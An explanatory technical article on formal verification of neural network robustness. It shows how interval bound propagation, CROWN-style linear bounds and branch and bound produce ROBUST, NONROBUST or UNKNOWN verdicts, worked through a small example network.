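# Certified adversarial robustness of neural networks: how branch-and-bound verification reaches ROBUST, NONROBUST and UNKNOWN verdicts

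## What do ROBUST, NONROBUST and UNKNOWN mean?

A trained classifier has certified adversarial robustness when there is a mathematical proof that its prediction stays the same for every input in a stated region. Programs called neural network verifiers produce these proofs. They take a network and a region of inputs and return one of three verdicts. ROBUST means the verifier has proved that the prediction is constant across the region. NONROBUST means it has found an input in the region to which the network gives a different class. UNKNOWN means it has done neither.

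Such proofs are of interest because very small changes to an input, often too slight for a person to see, can change the class a neural network predicts. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The documentation for *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a MathWorks verification function for MATLAB, shows a picture of peppers whose predicted class goes from "bell pepper" to "pillow" after an imperceptible change.

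Attackers usually find adversarial examples by gradient descent, and developers have responded with defences against particular attacks. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, worked against single-step attacks until multi-step attacks appeared. Defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then targeted distillation. A proof of robustness ends this cycle for the region it covers, because it holds for every input there, however an attacker searches.

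### Scores, margins and the input region

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, also called a logit, and predicting the class with the highest score. Layers of hidden neurons lie between the input and the scores. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result, its pre-activation z, through a nonlinear function. Most verification methods assume that this function is ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative z with 0.

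A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and three classes is small enough to work by hand:

- hidden neurons: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- class scores: A = 2.5 + h1, B = 2h1 + h2 and C = h1

At the input (0, 0) both hidden neurons output 0. The scores are then 2.5, 0 and 0, and the prediction is A.

Each verdict applies to a region around a reference input. The region usually contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the reference input's by at most a radius ε. In an image, all the pixels can change at once, each by at most ε. For the small network with reference input (0, 0), x1 and x2 each range over [−ε, ε], so the region is a square of side 2ε centred on the origin.

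The margin over a rival class is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival. In the small network, the margin over C is 2.5 at every input because h1 appears in both scores and cancels. The margin over B is (2.5 + h1) − (2h1 + h2) = 2.5 − h1 − h2. At the input (0.5, 0.2), h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.3, so the margin over B is 1.5 and the prediction is still A. This calculation covers only one of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

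### Robustness as a minimisation

Let y be the predicted class at the reference input, R the region, and m(x, k) the margin of y over a rival class k at the input x. Let m\* be the smallest margin anywhere in the region, over all rivals:

m\* = min over k ≠ y, and over x in R, of m(x, k)

The prediction is constant on R exactly when m\* > 0. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines local robustness this way. A verifier can check the rival classes one at a time, but to prove robustness it needs a positive minimum for each. If any rival wins at even one input in R, the network is not robust there.

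When m\* is exactly zero, a rival class ties with the predicted class at some input, and the output there depends on how the program breaks ties. Under the strict inequality, that input is a counterexample. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) also uses the strict form. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that every margin be at least zero, which allows ties. The two conventions give different answers only when the smallest margin is exactly zero.

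Definitions also differ in which class y is, and this choice matters more. Ren and colleagues use the class that the network predicts at the reference input, while Troxell and colleagues use the correct class. MathWorks lets the user choose the label, and its examples use the true label of each test image. If the network misclassifies the reference image and y is the true label, the margin is already negative at that image, so the network fails at every radius. If y is the predicted label instead, the same network can still receive a ROBUST verdict even though its prediction is wrong.

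### The evidence behind each verdict

Computing m\* exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. But a verdict requires only the sign of m\*, which bounds can determine.

A lower bound is a number L that is provably no greater than m\*. If L is positive, m\* is positive too, and the verdict is ROBUST. Upper bounds are easier to find, because the margin at any input in the region is an upper bound on m\*. If that margin is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample and the verdict is NONROBUST. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also describes getting lower bounds from verifiers and upper bounds from adversarial attacks.

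A ROBUST verdict covers every input in the region, so testing a sample of inputs cannot prove it, however large the sample. One counterexample in the region is enough to prove NONROBUST, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input, with some care over rounding.

The verdict is UNKNOWN when L is zero or negative and nobody has found a counterexample. Suppose that, for some radius, a verifier has shown that the small network's margin over B is at least −0.5, and the lowest margin found so far is 1.5, at the input (0.5, 0.2). The true minimum lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its sign is unknown.

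Verifiers compute lower bounds on a relaxation, a simplified stand-in that contains everything the network can do on the region and possibly more. The −0.5 may come from behavior that the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce, so it is not evidence that the network is nonrobust. Whether a verifier can prove a robust network robust can depend heavily on the tool. Troxell and colleagues built verification problems whose answers they could prove on paper, including 14 robust ones in which pairs of hidden neurons interact in a way that simple relaxations miss. With ten minutes per problem, the verifier PyRAT proved all 14 robust, α,β-CROWN proved 13 and Marabou proved 2.

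Some authors nevertheless sort inputs into only two categories. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) counts robust inputs with loose bounds as false negatives, "verified incorrectly as non-robust". The same paper notes that the share of test inputs a verifier proves robust is a lower limit on the true share of robust inputs, and the share that withstands a strong attack is an upper limit. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that receive the verdict ROBUST, is a lower limit of this kind.

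In one MathWorks example, the limits on the share of robust images are far apart. The function checked 500 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1, and returned 38 "verified", 0 "violated" and 462 "unproven". From these results alone, the network could be robust on anywhere from 7.6% to 100% of the images, because an unproven image may or may not be robust.

The same caution applies to radii. Another MathWorks example runs the function on one image at radii from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.005. It takes 0.06, the last radius at which the function returns "verified", as the largest perturbation that leaves the class unchanged. But this result only proves that the image is safe at 0.06. The image may be safe well beyond that radius, unless the function returned "violated" at 0.065.

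A NONROBUST verdict establishes that a counterexample exists, but not how common counterexamples are or whether they matter. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, points out that a domain expert may not regard a formally valid counterexample as a real violation.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it returns ROBUST only when the network is robust on the region. It is complete if it decides every case given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as a function that can return −1, 0 or 1, and a complete verifier as one that can return only −1 or 1.

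Methods that compute a single bound from a relaxation are typically sound and incomplete. A positive bound proves the property, but if the relaxation is too loose, the method returns what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, even when the property is true. MathWorks lists CROWN and α-CROWN, two bounding methods in its toolbox, as incomplete. It lists β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound (splitting the problem into subproblems and bounding each), as complete for networks whose only nonlinearities are piecewise linear, such as ReLU.

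In practice, a complete verifier can also return UNKNOWN, because it runs under a time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and recorded unfinished queries as unknown. In the main results, 1% to 5% of instances timed out, depending on the model.

Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone. A program that always answers UNKNOWN is sound. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every robust case, and they observe that an ordinary attack meets this definition if it returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such an attack also returns "true" for every network whose counterexamples it fails to find.

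Papers define soundness differently, which affects how to read a tool's output. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls an algorithm sound only if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples are genuine. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires a sound algorithm to be correct only when it answers "holds", and treats the correctness of "violated" as part of completeness. Under the second definition, a sound but incomplete solver may return "violated" because its relaxation includes forbidden outputs that the network never produces. If such a solver returns "violated" without a concrete input that violates the property, the answer means no more than UNKNOWN.

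A verifier can be unsound even when its method is sound in theory. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs in the implementation can cause this, and rounding errors can too. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, therefore penalizes wrong verdicts heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct ROBUST or NONROBUST verdict earns 10 points, a timeout, error or "unknown" earns 0, and an incorrect verdict loses 150. One wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones, so returning "unknown" is the better choice when a verdict is in doubt.

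### The labels that tools print

Many verifiers report robustness as "unsat", a term from logic solvers, which look for values that satisfy a set of constraints. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) explains that the constraints describe an adversarial example. For the small network, they would require that x1 and x2 both lie in [−ε, ε] and that either B ≥ A or C ≥ A. If some input satisfies these constraints, the verifier answers "sat" and that input is a counterexample. If no input does, the verifier answers "unsat" and the network is robust.

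NeuralSAT, the verifier in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), follows this convention. So does *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), although its algorithm prints "robust" and "nonrobust". In that algorithm's encoding, each layer of the network only adds constraints, so the solver can stop early if the constraints for the first few layers already contradict each other.

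| Source | ROBUST | NONROBUST | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues (VNN-COMP) | hold, unsat | violated, sat | unknown, timeout |
| MathWorks (MATLAB) | verified | violated | unproven |
| Szász and colleagues | true | false | unknown |
| *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* | holds | violated, if the solver is complete | unknown |
| *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* | robust | nonrobust | none |

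The words "sat" and "unsat" are easy to read backwards, and papers sometimes use them confusingly. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, write that SAT means an adversarial example violates the safety property, and in the same sentence that SAT "is referred to as safe". In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the subscript "Sat" marks a function that is non-negative when the output is desirable. Sign conventions can also differ, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* defines its margin so that a negative worst case means robust. The reliable way to interpret a result is to check the formula that the tool solves. If the formula describes a counterexample, "unsat" means that no counterexample exists.

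### What a ROBUST verdict leaves out

A ROBUST verdict applies only to one reference input and one radius, so it does not guarantee robustness around the next input. For example, if a verifier proves the small network robust on the square around (0, 0) with ε = 0.1, the result does not apply to the input (3, 0), where B scores 9 and A scores 5.5.

Some researchers have therefore worked on global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class. No classifier that uses more than one class can meet this requirement, because two inputs within ε of each other can always lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. Cullen and colleagues describe the usual solution, which lets the network abstain near its boundaries and counts an abstention as agreeing with any class. They also report that the resulting methods support fewer kinds of network.

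The verdict also covers only one kind of change. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can alter many pixel values by far more than ε, although a person would call the two pictures the same. Cullen and colleagues note that the standard regions are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and that the usual certificates don't cover other types of attack, such as backdoors planted during training or theft of the model.

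The guarantee is absolute within its region. Randomized smoothing, a popular alternative, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, because it certifies an averaged version of the classifier by sampling the classifier's predictions under random noise.

Finally, a ROBUST verdict shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same class is robust everywhere but useless. Cullen and colleagues raise this problem with the security claims that people make for certificates. They argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, so an input that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can have one too. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. Their objection concerns how people use the proofs, not whether the proofs are valid.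 On a labelled test set, certified accuracy avoids the problem by counting only inputs that the network classifies correctly. A deployed system has no labels, so its predictions can't be checked this way.

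## How do interval bounds on class scores produce a verdict?

A verifier can return ROBUST once it has a positive lower bound on the margin over every rival class. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to get such bounds. It replaces each number in the network's computation with a lowest and a highest possible value, starting with the input region and continuing layer by layer until every class score has an interval. This method is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bound propagation methods.

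### The interval rules

IBP needs one rule for the weighted sums, which make up an affine layer, and one for ReLU.

An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. Suppose each input x_j lies in an interval with centre μ_j and radius r_j, where the radius is half the interval's width. The intervals for the outputs then have

- centre: Wμ + b
- radius: |W|r

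where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The centre is the layer's output at the middle of the input box. As for the radius, moving x_j by up to r_j changes output i by up to |W_ij| r_j in either direction. In the worst case all these changes push the same way, so they add up.

The rule for ReLU works on the endpoints. Because ReLU never decreases, it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

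In the small network at ε = 1, x1 and x2 both have centre 0 and radius 1. The pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies in [−2, 2]. Both neurons are unstable, meaning that their intervals allow negative and positive pre-activations. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The affine rule gives the scores:

- A = 2.5 + h1 has centre 3.5 and radius 1, so it lies in [2.5, 4.5]
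- B = 2h1 + h2 has centre 3 and radius 3, so it lies in [0, 6]
- C = h1 has centre 1 and radius 1, so it lies in [0, 2]

These intervals always contain the true range of each score. The rule for each step gives limits that cover every output the step can produce from inputs within their own limits. The region sets the limits on the network's inputs, so the first layer's outputs stay within their limits, and so do those of each later layer, up to the scores. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) also shows that shrinking the region never widens the intervals, and that IBP returns the network's actual output when the region is a single point.

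The intervals can also contain values that the network never produces. At ε = 1, h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h2 is 0. The pairs (h1, h2) that occur fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The intervals for h1 and h2 allow the whole square from (0, 0) to (2, 2), but no input produces the half outside the triangle.

### Testing the scores

The simplest test gives a ROBUST verdict if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every rival's score. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives a lower bound on the margin.

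The bounds immediately rule out class C, since A's lower bound minus C's upper bound is positive (2.5 − 2 = 0.5). For B, the same difference is negative (2.5 − 6 = −3.5). The intervals of A and B overlap, so the verdict is UNKNOWN.

The verdict is not NONROBUST, because no input has a margin of −3.5. That figure combines the lowest value of A, which requires h1 = 0, with the highest value of B, which requires h1 = 2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda et al.) calls such a result a false alarm. The network is robust here because the margin over B, 2.5 − h1 − h2, never falls below 0.5. When both hidden neurons are positive, h1 + h2 equals 2x1, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, the sum is that neuron's output, which is also at most 2.

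Overlap can also occur when a network really is nonrobust. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* has examples of both, using networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. The expected advice is "Weak Right", and the input region allows for uncertainty in the speeds of the two aircraft. With 8% uncertainty, the verification function rules out both left turns but returns "unproven" for "Strong Right" and "Clear-of-Conflict", whose score intervals overlap with that of "Weak Right". A tighter bounding method then proves the network robust on the same region. With 25% uncertainty, even the tighter method returns "unproven", and a search finds a counterexample on its eighth attempt. (Both methods use sloped bounds, which are tighter than plain intervals, but overlap means the same thing.)

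Score intervals alone can prove a network nonrobust only if a rival class's lowest score is at least as high as the highest score of the class under test. Every input in the region is then a counterexample. This cannot happen if the class under test is the network's prediction at the reference input, because that input belongs to the region, but it can happen if the label is wrong. For example, when MathWorks entered "Strong Right" as the expected advice in the same encounter, with 3% uncertainty, the function returned "violated".

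### Testing the margin

Subtracting two separate intervals ignores the fact that both scores are weighted sums of the same hidden neurons. Their difference, the margin, is also a weighted sum, with weights equal to the predicted class's weights minus the rival's. So a verifier can treat the margin as a single output neuron and apply the affine rule to it once. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) merge the score difference into the last layer this way in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and report a small but consistent improvement, especially for models with limited capacity.

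For A against B, the merged expression is 2.5 − h1 − h2. Its centre is 0.5 and its radius is 2, so the lower bound rises from −3.5 to −1.5. The gain comes from h1, which appears in both scores. The score test sets h1 to 0 in A and to 2 in B, where its weight is 2, and this lowers the bound by 4. In the merged expression, one h1 cancels and the other lowers the bound by at most 2. For A against C, the bound now equals the true margin, 2.5.

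More generally, if a hidden neuron has weight a in one score and b in the other, it adds (|a| + |b|)r to the radius in the score test and |a − b|r in the margin test. Merging never loosens the bound, and it tightens the bound whenever a and b have the same sign. It doesn't reduce the contribution of h2, which appears only in B.

At a general radius ε, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2ε], which gives the following results for A against B:

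| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Value at ε = 1 | Positive for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score test | 2.5 − 6ε | −3.5 | about 0.417 |
| Margin test | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| True minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Class C does not change these limits, since both tests rule it out at every radius below 1.25. The network is robust at radii from 0.625 up to 1.25, but neither interval test can prove it. The margin test still allows h1 and h2 to be at their maximum together, a combination that lies in the half of the square no input reaches.

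### How the error grows with depth

The remaining error has the same cause as the one that merging removed. Interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of a quantity as if they could vary independently, which is called the dependency problem. A simple example, from Baader and colleagues, is x − x for x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but the interval rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. In the small network, h1 and h2 both depend on x1 and x2, but IBP loses this connection when it gives each neuron its own interval. IBP also loses the link between an unstable ReLU's output and its pre-activation. The output interval is correct, but the bounds allow an output of 0 alongside a pre-activation of 2.

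These losses multiply from layer to layer, even without ReLUs. Suppose every layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and both values start in [−1, 1]. Two layers produce (2a, 2b), so the true range of each output is [−2, 2]. IBP doubles the radius at each layer, so it gives [−4, 4]. After four layers the true range is [−4, 4] and IBP gives [−16, 16]. After twenty layers the IBP interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

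Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for networks without ReLUs. With L layers and an input radius of ε in every coordinate, the radii of the outputs are

- exact: |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε
- IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε

where ε stands for a list with ε in every position. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, which lets positive and negative terms cancel. IBP removes the minus signs first, so nothing can cancel. In a two-layer network the results agree for every input box only under a strict condition. For each pair of an input and an output, the products of weights along the paths between them must never have opposite signs.

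Random weights rarely meet this condition. For two layers with 500 neurons between them, Mao and colleagues calculate that the exact width is on average about 5.6% of the IBP width. They prove that this ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. Training doesn't necessarily raise it. In a four-layer image classifier that they trained on attacked images, the ratio was about 0.1% for very small regions.

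### Interval bounds on large networks

Earlier researchers had tried IBP, but Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind were the first to make it work on networks of practical size. They put the interval bounds into the training loss, so that the network learned weights for which the bounds were tight. IBP is fast enough to use during training. The centre and radius form takes two matrix multiplications per affine layer, so bounding a whole region takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs.

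Their largest network had 1.8 million hidden neurons and sorted reduced-size ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255, IBP gave it a certified accuracy of 6.13%. That is low, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would reach only 0.1%, and no one had previously proved any robustness of this kind on ImageNet.

Gowal and colleagues could compare IBP with a much slower exact solver on smaller networks. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, IBP certified 97.08% of test images and the solver 97.77%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, IBP certified 44.12% at ε = 2/255 and the solver 50.02%. About 6% of the CIFAR-10 test images were therefore UNKNOWN under IBP but certified by the solver. All these networks were trained using interval bounds, and they note that the bounds can be quite weak for other networks.

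### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

Certified accuracy remains far below ordinary accuracy. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Theorists have asked whether the use of intervals itself limits certified accuracy.

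The bounds IBP gives depend on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues consider the function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. The formulas 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute it. On [0, 2] the function's true range is [0, 1]. IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and exactly [0, 1] for the second, where the inner ReLU keeps the result from going above 1 and the outer ReLU keeps it from going below 0.

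They prove that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. They cut the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a small network for each. ReLUs clip each network's output to the height of its slice, so no slice can add more than δ/2 to the error. By construction, at most two slices add error at each end of the interval.

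The theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find such a network. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend it to most common activation functions, but the size of their construction grows exponentially. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient construction exists. Even someone who already has a robust network may find it hard to build an equivalent one that IBP can certify.

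IBP also has limits that no choice of ReLU network can remove. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the output should be negative at the outer two and positive at 0. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can satisfy this robustly at every radius below 1, but for any ReLU network, there is some radius below 1 at which IBP cannot prove it. Since the output changes sign at −1 and 1, it must be 0 at both points. The paper shows that whenever a network gives the same output at two such points, the IBP bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. Here, the bounds include 0 even though the true output is positive throughout the interval, so the proof fails.

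This is compatible with the positive theorem, which allows an error of δ. The three-point result requires proofs at every radius up to the midpoint between classes. At any fixed radius below 1, some network passes. Mirman and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of the accuracy gap seen in practice, but it can't by itself explain a gap at one fixed radius. Their theorem about networks with one hidden layer applies at fixed radii too. If nine or more points are spaced 2 apart and the required outputs alternate between −1 and 1, no such network can have an IBP proof at radius 0.5.

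Interval bounds also cannot be exact for some very simple functions. One network for max(x, y) computes y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], IBP gives [0, 2], but evaluating the function at two corners of the box gives the true range, [0, 1]. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact interval bounds on every box. The same is true of every convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately, including those with sloped bounds.

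The impossibility results over the real numbers do not apply to computer arithmetic, which has only finitely many numbers, so a network has to match only finitely many inputs and boxes. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any robust classifier on such numbers, there is a network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust.

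## How do linear bounds give a tighter margin?

Interval bounds leave the small network undecided at ε = 1 because they do not record which inputs make h1 and h2 large. Linear bounds keep some of that information by enclosing each ReLU between two linear functions of its pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of earlier neurons. A verifier can then work backward from the margin through the layers to get a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over the input box is easy to compute.

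### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Both functions are linear, so only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, need an approximation.

The graph of ReLU is flat up to z = 0 and then rises with slope 1. Because it only bends upwards, a straight line joining two points on the graph stays on or above it between those points. Joining the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u) gives the upper line:

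ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This line is the tightest straight upper bound, since it touches the ReLU graph at both ends. The gap between the line and the graph is widest at z = 0, where the line has height −lu/(u − l) and ReLU is 0.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The line matches ReLU for negative z if α = 0 and for positive z if α = 1, but no single line matches it on both sides.

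In the small network at ε = 1, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line is z/2 + 1. A worked example in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) has the same pre-activation bounds and the same upper line.

### The backward pass

Two well-known methods use these lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which also handles activations other than ReLU. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly soon afterwards. Both work backwards from the output:

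1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, a low output lowers the margin, so use the lower line. If its coefficient is negative, a high output lowers the margin, so use the upper line.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and add up the coefficients of each neuron in that layer.
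4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, then minimise the resulting linear function over the region.

Step 2 uses the sign of the collected coefficient, not of a single weight. Two paths from a neuron to the output can have opposite effects on the margin, and adding these effects before taking the sign lets them cancel.

The last step has a closed form. Let the linear function be a·x + b, with one coefficient a_j per input. Over a box of radius ε around x⁰, each input moves to whichever end lowers the function, so the minimum is

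a·x⁰ + b − ε(|a_1| + … + |a_n|)

If the region instead limits the Euclidean distance from x⁰, the sum in brackets becomes the Euclidean length of a. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* derives both cases from Hölder's inequality.

On the small network, the margin over B is 2.5 − h1 − h2. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons get their upper lines:

- h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
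- h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, because x2 cancels. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − x1, which falls to −0.5 when x1 = 1. The interval bound was −1.5 and the true minimum is 0.5, so the linear bound removes half of the error, but it is still negative and the verdict remains UNKNOWN.

The remaining error comes from the gap between the upper lines and ReLU. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1 and both neurons output 1, but each line gives an upper bound of 1.5. At (1, 1), the line for h1 is exact, but the line for h2 gives 1 where the neuron outputs 0. The total error is 1 at both inputs.

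At radius ε, the upper line is z/2 + ε and the margin is at least 2.5 − 3ε. This proves the network robust at every radius below 5/6 (about 0.833), compared with 0.625 for intervals and a true limit of 1.25.

The backward pass also removes the error that intervals build up in layers without ReLUs, because it multiplies the weight matrices together before taking absolute values. In the earlier twenty-layer example, it gives the true range.

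A sloped line can still give a looser bound than an interval. For a single neuron with pre-activation in [−2, 2], the lower line with α = 1 gives a lower bound of −2, although a ReLU output is never negative. DeepPoly therefore stores a lower and an upper line and a lower and an upper number for each neuron, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

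### Why earlier layers come first

The upper line is valid only if z stays between l and u. If a verifier wrongly used [−1, 1] for a neuron whose pre-activation reaches 2, the upper line would be z/2 + 0.5. At z = 2 the line gives 1.5, which is less than the neuron's output of 2, so a bound computed from it could lead to a false ROBUST verdict.

A verifier therefore needs sound bounds on every pre-activation before it can bound the margin. It can compute them exactly for the first hidden layer, because those pre-activations are linear functions of the input. For the second layer, it treats each pre-activation as an output and runs a backward pass from there to the input, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. These bounds determine which second-layer neurons are unstable and which lines bound their outputs. The verifier then repeats the process for each later layer and finally bounds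 the margin.

These extra passes take up most of the running time. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a total running time of order m²n³, compared with mn³ for a single pass from the last layer. Even so, in 2018 CROWN took only about a minute on one processor core to handle a network with more than 10,000 neurons. The passes for the neurons of one layer don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

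Errors also accumulate through the network. A loose interval for an early neuron raises its upper line, which loosens the intervals of later neurons and raises their upper lines.

The lines change with ε, so the margin bound for a deep network has no simple formula like 2.5 − 3ε. CROWN instead uses binary search to find the largest radius it can certify. It computes all the bounds at one radius, then tries a larger radius if the margin bound is positive and a smaller one if it is not.

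### Choosing the lower slopes

The small example didn't use the lower lines, because both coefficients were negative. In most networks some coefficients are positive, and then the choice of α affects how tight the bound is.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). CROWN instead sets the lower slope α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the certified radius, averaged over 100 test images, by 19% to 26% on their larger networks. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with box-shaped regions, the average radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169.

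A small area does not guarantee a good bound, however. Take the function ReLU(z) − z/2 for z in [−2, 2]. It equals |z|/2, so its true minimum is 0. The coefficient of ReLU is positive, and replacing it by αz gives the lower bound (α − 0.5)z, whose minimum over the interval is −2|α − 0.5|:

| α | Lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 |

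CROWN's rule picks α = 1 here, which gives −1. The Fast-Lin slope happens to be 0.5, which gives the exact answer. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses z, which a rule applied to one neuron at a time cannot take into account.

Plain CROWN and DeepPoly also compute one bound and stop, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that more running time cannot improve it. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues optimised the slopes. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, treats the final bound as a function of all the α values and increases it by gradient ascent. In the example, starting at α = 1 gives a bound of −1. The gradient shows that a smaller α would raise the bound, so each step moves α towards 0.5. If a step takes any α outside the range from 0 to 1, the method moves it back to the nearest endpoint.

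Every α in that range gives a valid line, so every intermediate result is a sound bound, though poor optimisation leaves it looser. The verifier can therefore stop after any number of steps, and it can return ROBUST as soon as the bound turns positive.

When branch and bound splits a problem, the lower bound on each part should be at least as high as the bound before the split. But gradient ascent may miss the best slopes, so the bound can fall. Ren and colleagues found that it fell in 0.1% to 3.4% of splitting steps, depending on the network, in α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on α-CROWN. They attribute this to the changing slopes.

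### The triangle relaxation

The backward pass uses one lower line per neuron, but both extreme lines hold at once: the output is at least 0 and at least z. Together with the upper line, these conditions confine the pair (z, h), where h is the neuron's output, to a triangle:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u]. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. All three conditions are linear, and so are the affine layers and the input limits. Finding the smallest margin that satisfies them all is therefore a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers handle exactly. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes the backward pass as a greedy way of solving such programs approximately.

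On the small network, solving the linear program exactly gives no tighter margin than the backward pass. The margin 2.5 − h1 − h2 shrinks as h1 and h2 grow, so only the upper lines limit how low it can go, and the backward pass already uses those. The linear program allows x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, which lies in both triangles and gives a margin of −0.5.

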